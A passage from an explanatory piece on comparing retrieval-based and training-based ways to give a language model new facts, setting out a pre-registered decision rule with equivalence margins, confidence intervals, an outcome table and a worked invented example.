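The other objection is that the two methods can't be compared because a retrieval system has access to its source and a trained model doesn't. Most of the test questions still have the same correct answer for both systems, since either should plan a journey to Tallis. The evaluator can remove phrases such as "according to the notice" before grading to keep the grader from guessing which method was used.

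The evaluator should report results from challenges to the notice itself separately for each route and leave them out of the main comparison. In a same-cost comparison, a visible source is one of the product's features, and buyers may value it.

### Deciding in advance what would count

The evaluator should write down the decision rule before seeing any test results. The rule treats 5 points as the smallest difference worth acting on. Two arms are practically equal if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Kaplan uses the same kind of interval to state how large a difference could exist despite a result of "no change". An arm clearly leads if the 95% interval for the difference in its favor is entirely above zero and the two arms are not practically equal.

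Each route also has to clearly outperform its irrelevant-documents arm, and its accuracy on preserved facts may not fall more than 5 points below the original model's. The arm with both routes has to meet the same requirement on preserved facts. If only one route meets both requirements, it wins. The evaluator can add other conditions, such as a minimum rate of accepting reliable corrections.

| Result | Conclusion |
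|---|---|
| Neither route passes the checks | Neither |
| Both routes together have a clear lead over retrieval alone and over training alone | Both together |
| Retrieval has a clear lead over training, and adding training brings no further clear lead | Memory |
| Training has a clear lead over retrieval, and adding retrieval brings no further clear lead | Weights |
| The routes are practically equal, and combining them brings no clear lead | The cheaper route |
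| Anything else | Undecided |

"Undecided" is a separate outcome because failing to find a difference doesn't show that the routes are equal. With 384 facts and a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error is about 1.8 points. An observed difference of 1 point would have a 90% interval from about −2 to 4, so the routes would count as practically equal. A difference of 3 points would have a 90% interval from about 0 to 6 and a 95% interval that includes zero, so the result would be undecided.

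In the invented result, memory leads weights by 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 11.5 to 18.5. The combined system, which uses both routes, leads memory by 5 points. If the per-fact differences between the combined system and memory have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval is about 3 to 7, a clear lead. If the checks on preserved facts also succeed, the rule selects the combined system in the same-information comparison. In a same-cost comparison, the combined system's budget must cover generated documents and training as well as a store. If the total exceeds the limit, the combined system is not eligible, and a retrieval system that fits the budget could win.
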